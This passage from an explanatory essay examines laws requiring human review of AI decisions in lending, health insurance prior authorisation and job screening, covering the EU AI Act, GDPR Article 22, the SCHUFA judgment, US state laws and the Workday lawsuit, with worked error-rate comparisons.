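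If the two people are as accurate as the loan officer and their errors are independent, they would both confirm only 4% of false matches, but also only 64% of correct ones. With a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, they would both confirm 8.8% of false matches. Some correlation is likely, because a lookalike who deceives one person may well deceive the other. The two may also work for the same organisation, and one of them can be the system's operator. Police, border and asylum authorities don't need the second person if EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate, although their mistakes can be among the most harmful.

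None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending, hiring and biometrics, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system already in use by the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly. A private lender that installs a gatekeeper before December 2027 and leaves it unchanged may therefore never have to comply with Article 14.

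### Refusals that no person reviews

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If a lender relies on contract or consent, an applicant can contest the decision and demand that a person intervene.

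A gatekeeper that goes first makes many decisions of this kind. In the earlier example, it rejects 260 of 1,000 applications, including 80 from good applicants, before the officer reads any. The right to human intervention helps only rejected applicants who use it. If one in ten did and the officer judged them as usual, about six of the 80 good applicants would get a loan.

Letting the officer go first may not solve the legal problem. The AI would veto 100 applications that the officer had approved. Although a person would have read each one, the refusals would still depend entirely on the AI. As worded, Article 22 also covers automatic approvals, because a loan contract has legal effects. A spotter may therefore need one of the exceptions too, though applicants who get their loans have little reason to complain.

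The EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered a less obvious case in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

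The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. It also reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, applicants would fall into a gap in the law. The agency would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it. Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless an exception applies, and the court left it to the German court to decide whether German law provided one.

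The judgment matters for gatekeepers because the court found it enough that a low score nearly always prevented a loan, without requiring that a high score guarantee one. An AI whose rejections are final meets that test, and one that officially only advises may meet it if officers almost always follow its rejections. But the case concerned an outside agency, so it is less clear how the ruling applies to a lender's own AI when an officer reads the whole file.

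The court gave no percentage for "strongly", and a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the officer is deferring to the AI. In the running example, an officer who never saw the AI's verdict would still refuse 160 of the 260 applications the AI rejects, or 62%. A lender could defend itself better by having officers judge a sample of applications without the AI's verdict and comparing the results.

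In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that this would weaken the prohibition and could reduce human intervention to a formality. A later draft by the member states dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. In October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the European Parliament had not yet agreed its position, so the existing article remained in force.

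### Health insurance in the United States

American insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's approval before giving a treatment. Iowa has one of the clearest laws on using AI for this. According to the National Law Review, the law allows an insurer's reviewers to use AI for the first review of a request, but AI can't be the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading it on grounds of medical necessity. Only a qualified reviewer or a clinician in the same field may deny a request.

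If the proposal is "pay for this treatment", such a law prevents the AI from being the sole decision-maker or a gatekeeper whose veto overrides a clinician. That leaves two possible arrangements, with the AI as a spotter or an adviser. Insurers have a practical reason to prefer a spotter, because clinicians then need to read only the requests the AI hasn't approved.

The next table shows the effect on 1,000 requests if the AI and the clinician are as accurate as the AI and the officer in the running example, and their errors are independent. Of these requests, 900 are for treatments that patients need.

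| Arrangement | Needed treatments refused | Unnecessary treatments paid for |
|---|---|---|
| AI as gatekeeper (not allowed) | 252 | 2 |
| AI alone (not allowed) | 90 | 10 |
| AI as spotter, clinician reads the rest | 18 | 28 |
| AI as spotter, clinician refuses half of the rest unread | 54 | 19 |
| AI as spotter, clinician refuses all of the rest unread | 90 | 10 |

The law therefore makes wrong approvals more likely and wrong rejections less likely. Compared with the AI alone, the spotter refuses 72 fewer needed treatments and pays for 18 more unnecessary ones.

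California's SB 1120, an earlier and less clear example in force since January 2025, bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. But according to Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers*, it also allows only a licensed physician or other health professional to determine medical necessity. Under a strict reading, that would apply to approvals as well as refusals, so AI could only advise. Approval by AI alone is therefore legally safer in Iowa than in California.

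Four states passed laws against AI denials in health insurance in 2025, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), and RISE's *AI health insurance laws* lists seven more for 2026. The laws differ in how much human review they require. Nebraska bars insurers from using AI as the sole basis for a denial, a rule that a brief human check might satisfy. Arizona requires the insurer's medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgement, according to the American Medical Association. Washington requires the reviewer to consider the patient's clinical history, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*.

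Several of these laws cover delays as well as denials, since a long delay can amount to a denial. But a spotter approves some requests at once and leaves the rest to wait for a clinician, so it always creates some delay. An insurer with too few clinicians could comply with the rule on denials and still keep patients from getting care in time.

WISeR, the Medicare pilot described earlier, also requires a clinician's review only for refusals. It began in six states in January 2026. The companies that run the reviews earn a share of the spending they prevent, so they have a financial reason to refuse requests. They can't refuse a request using software alone, but the reviewing clinicians work for the same companies. A bill in Congress, the Ban AI Denials in Medicare Act, would restrict the use of AI further.

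Congress had passed no significant law on AI in healthcare by May 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), so most of the legal protection comes from state laws. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that a presidential executive order could weaken enforcement of those laws and discourage stronger ones.

### Lawsuits over job screening

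The leading American lawsuit over AI hiring tools is about who is liable when they screen people out. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday and got none of them. He sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination. In July 2024, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, because Mobley alleged that its software helped decide whom to reject rather than merely applying the employers' criteria.

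In May 2025, the judge provisionally allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. As in the SCHUFA case, the supplier, Workday, argued that its customers make the decisions, and the court looked at how the software affects applicants.

The lawsuit is about whether the software puts some groups at a disadvantage, and it does not seek a requirement that a person approve each rejection. An employer could therefore probably not defeat a similar claim just by having a recruiter sign the AI's rejections. Using the AI as a spotter would not necessarily help either, because an AI that approves younger applicants more readily also leaves fewer jobs for older ones.

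### Is a required signature worth having?

The best argument for these one-sided rules is that the organisation bears only part of the harm from a wrong refusal. Suppose an unnecessary treatment wastes $5,000, and refusing a needed one does $10,000 of harm to the patient but costs the insurer only $500 in complaints. With one request in ten unnecessary, K is about 1.1 for the insurer, which would do best to let the AI decide alone. Counting the patient's harm instead reduces K to about 0.06, and the spotter is then the best arrangement. The insurer has no financial reason to choose the arrangement that is better overall, so the law has to require it.

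Patients also rarely challenge wrong refusals. InsuranceNewsNet's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* reports that Josh Becker, the state senator who wrote SB 1120, said American health insurers denied more than 49 million claims in 2021 and customers appealed less than 0.2% of them. These figures don't show how many denials were wrong. But with so few appeals, a safeguard that works only when patients complain would miss nearly all the wrong denials, whereas a compulsory review doesn't require a complaint.

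The main objection, and a realistic one, is that a clinician may sign refusals without reading them, which leaves the AI deciding alone, as in the last row of the insurance table. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A simple program had picked out the requests by comparing tests with diagnoses. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account.

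Other evidence suggests that reviewers often disagree with an AI. The Swedish screening panels dismissed nearly all the scans that only the AI had flagged. In the MIT Solve experiment, people passed many entries that the AI had rejected, though fewer than when they judged without it. If clinicians behave like the people in that experiment, a required review will prevent some wrong refusals, but fewer than a review done without seeing the AI's decision.

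The wording of the law can't settle this, because an insurer's records look much the same whether or not the clinician read the file. Utah will require insurers to publish their approval and denial rates from 2027, but those rates combine the AI's decisions with the clinicians'. The share of requests that clinicians approve after the AI has declined to approve them would be more useful. In the example, careful clinicians would approve 90 of 180 such requests, while clinicians who signed every refusal would approve none. A low share could also mean that the AI is very accurate, so a regulator would need independent doctors to re-examine some of the refusals before drawing a conclusion.
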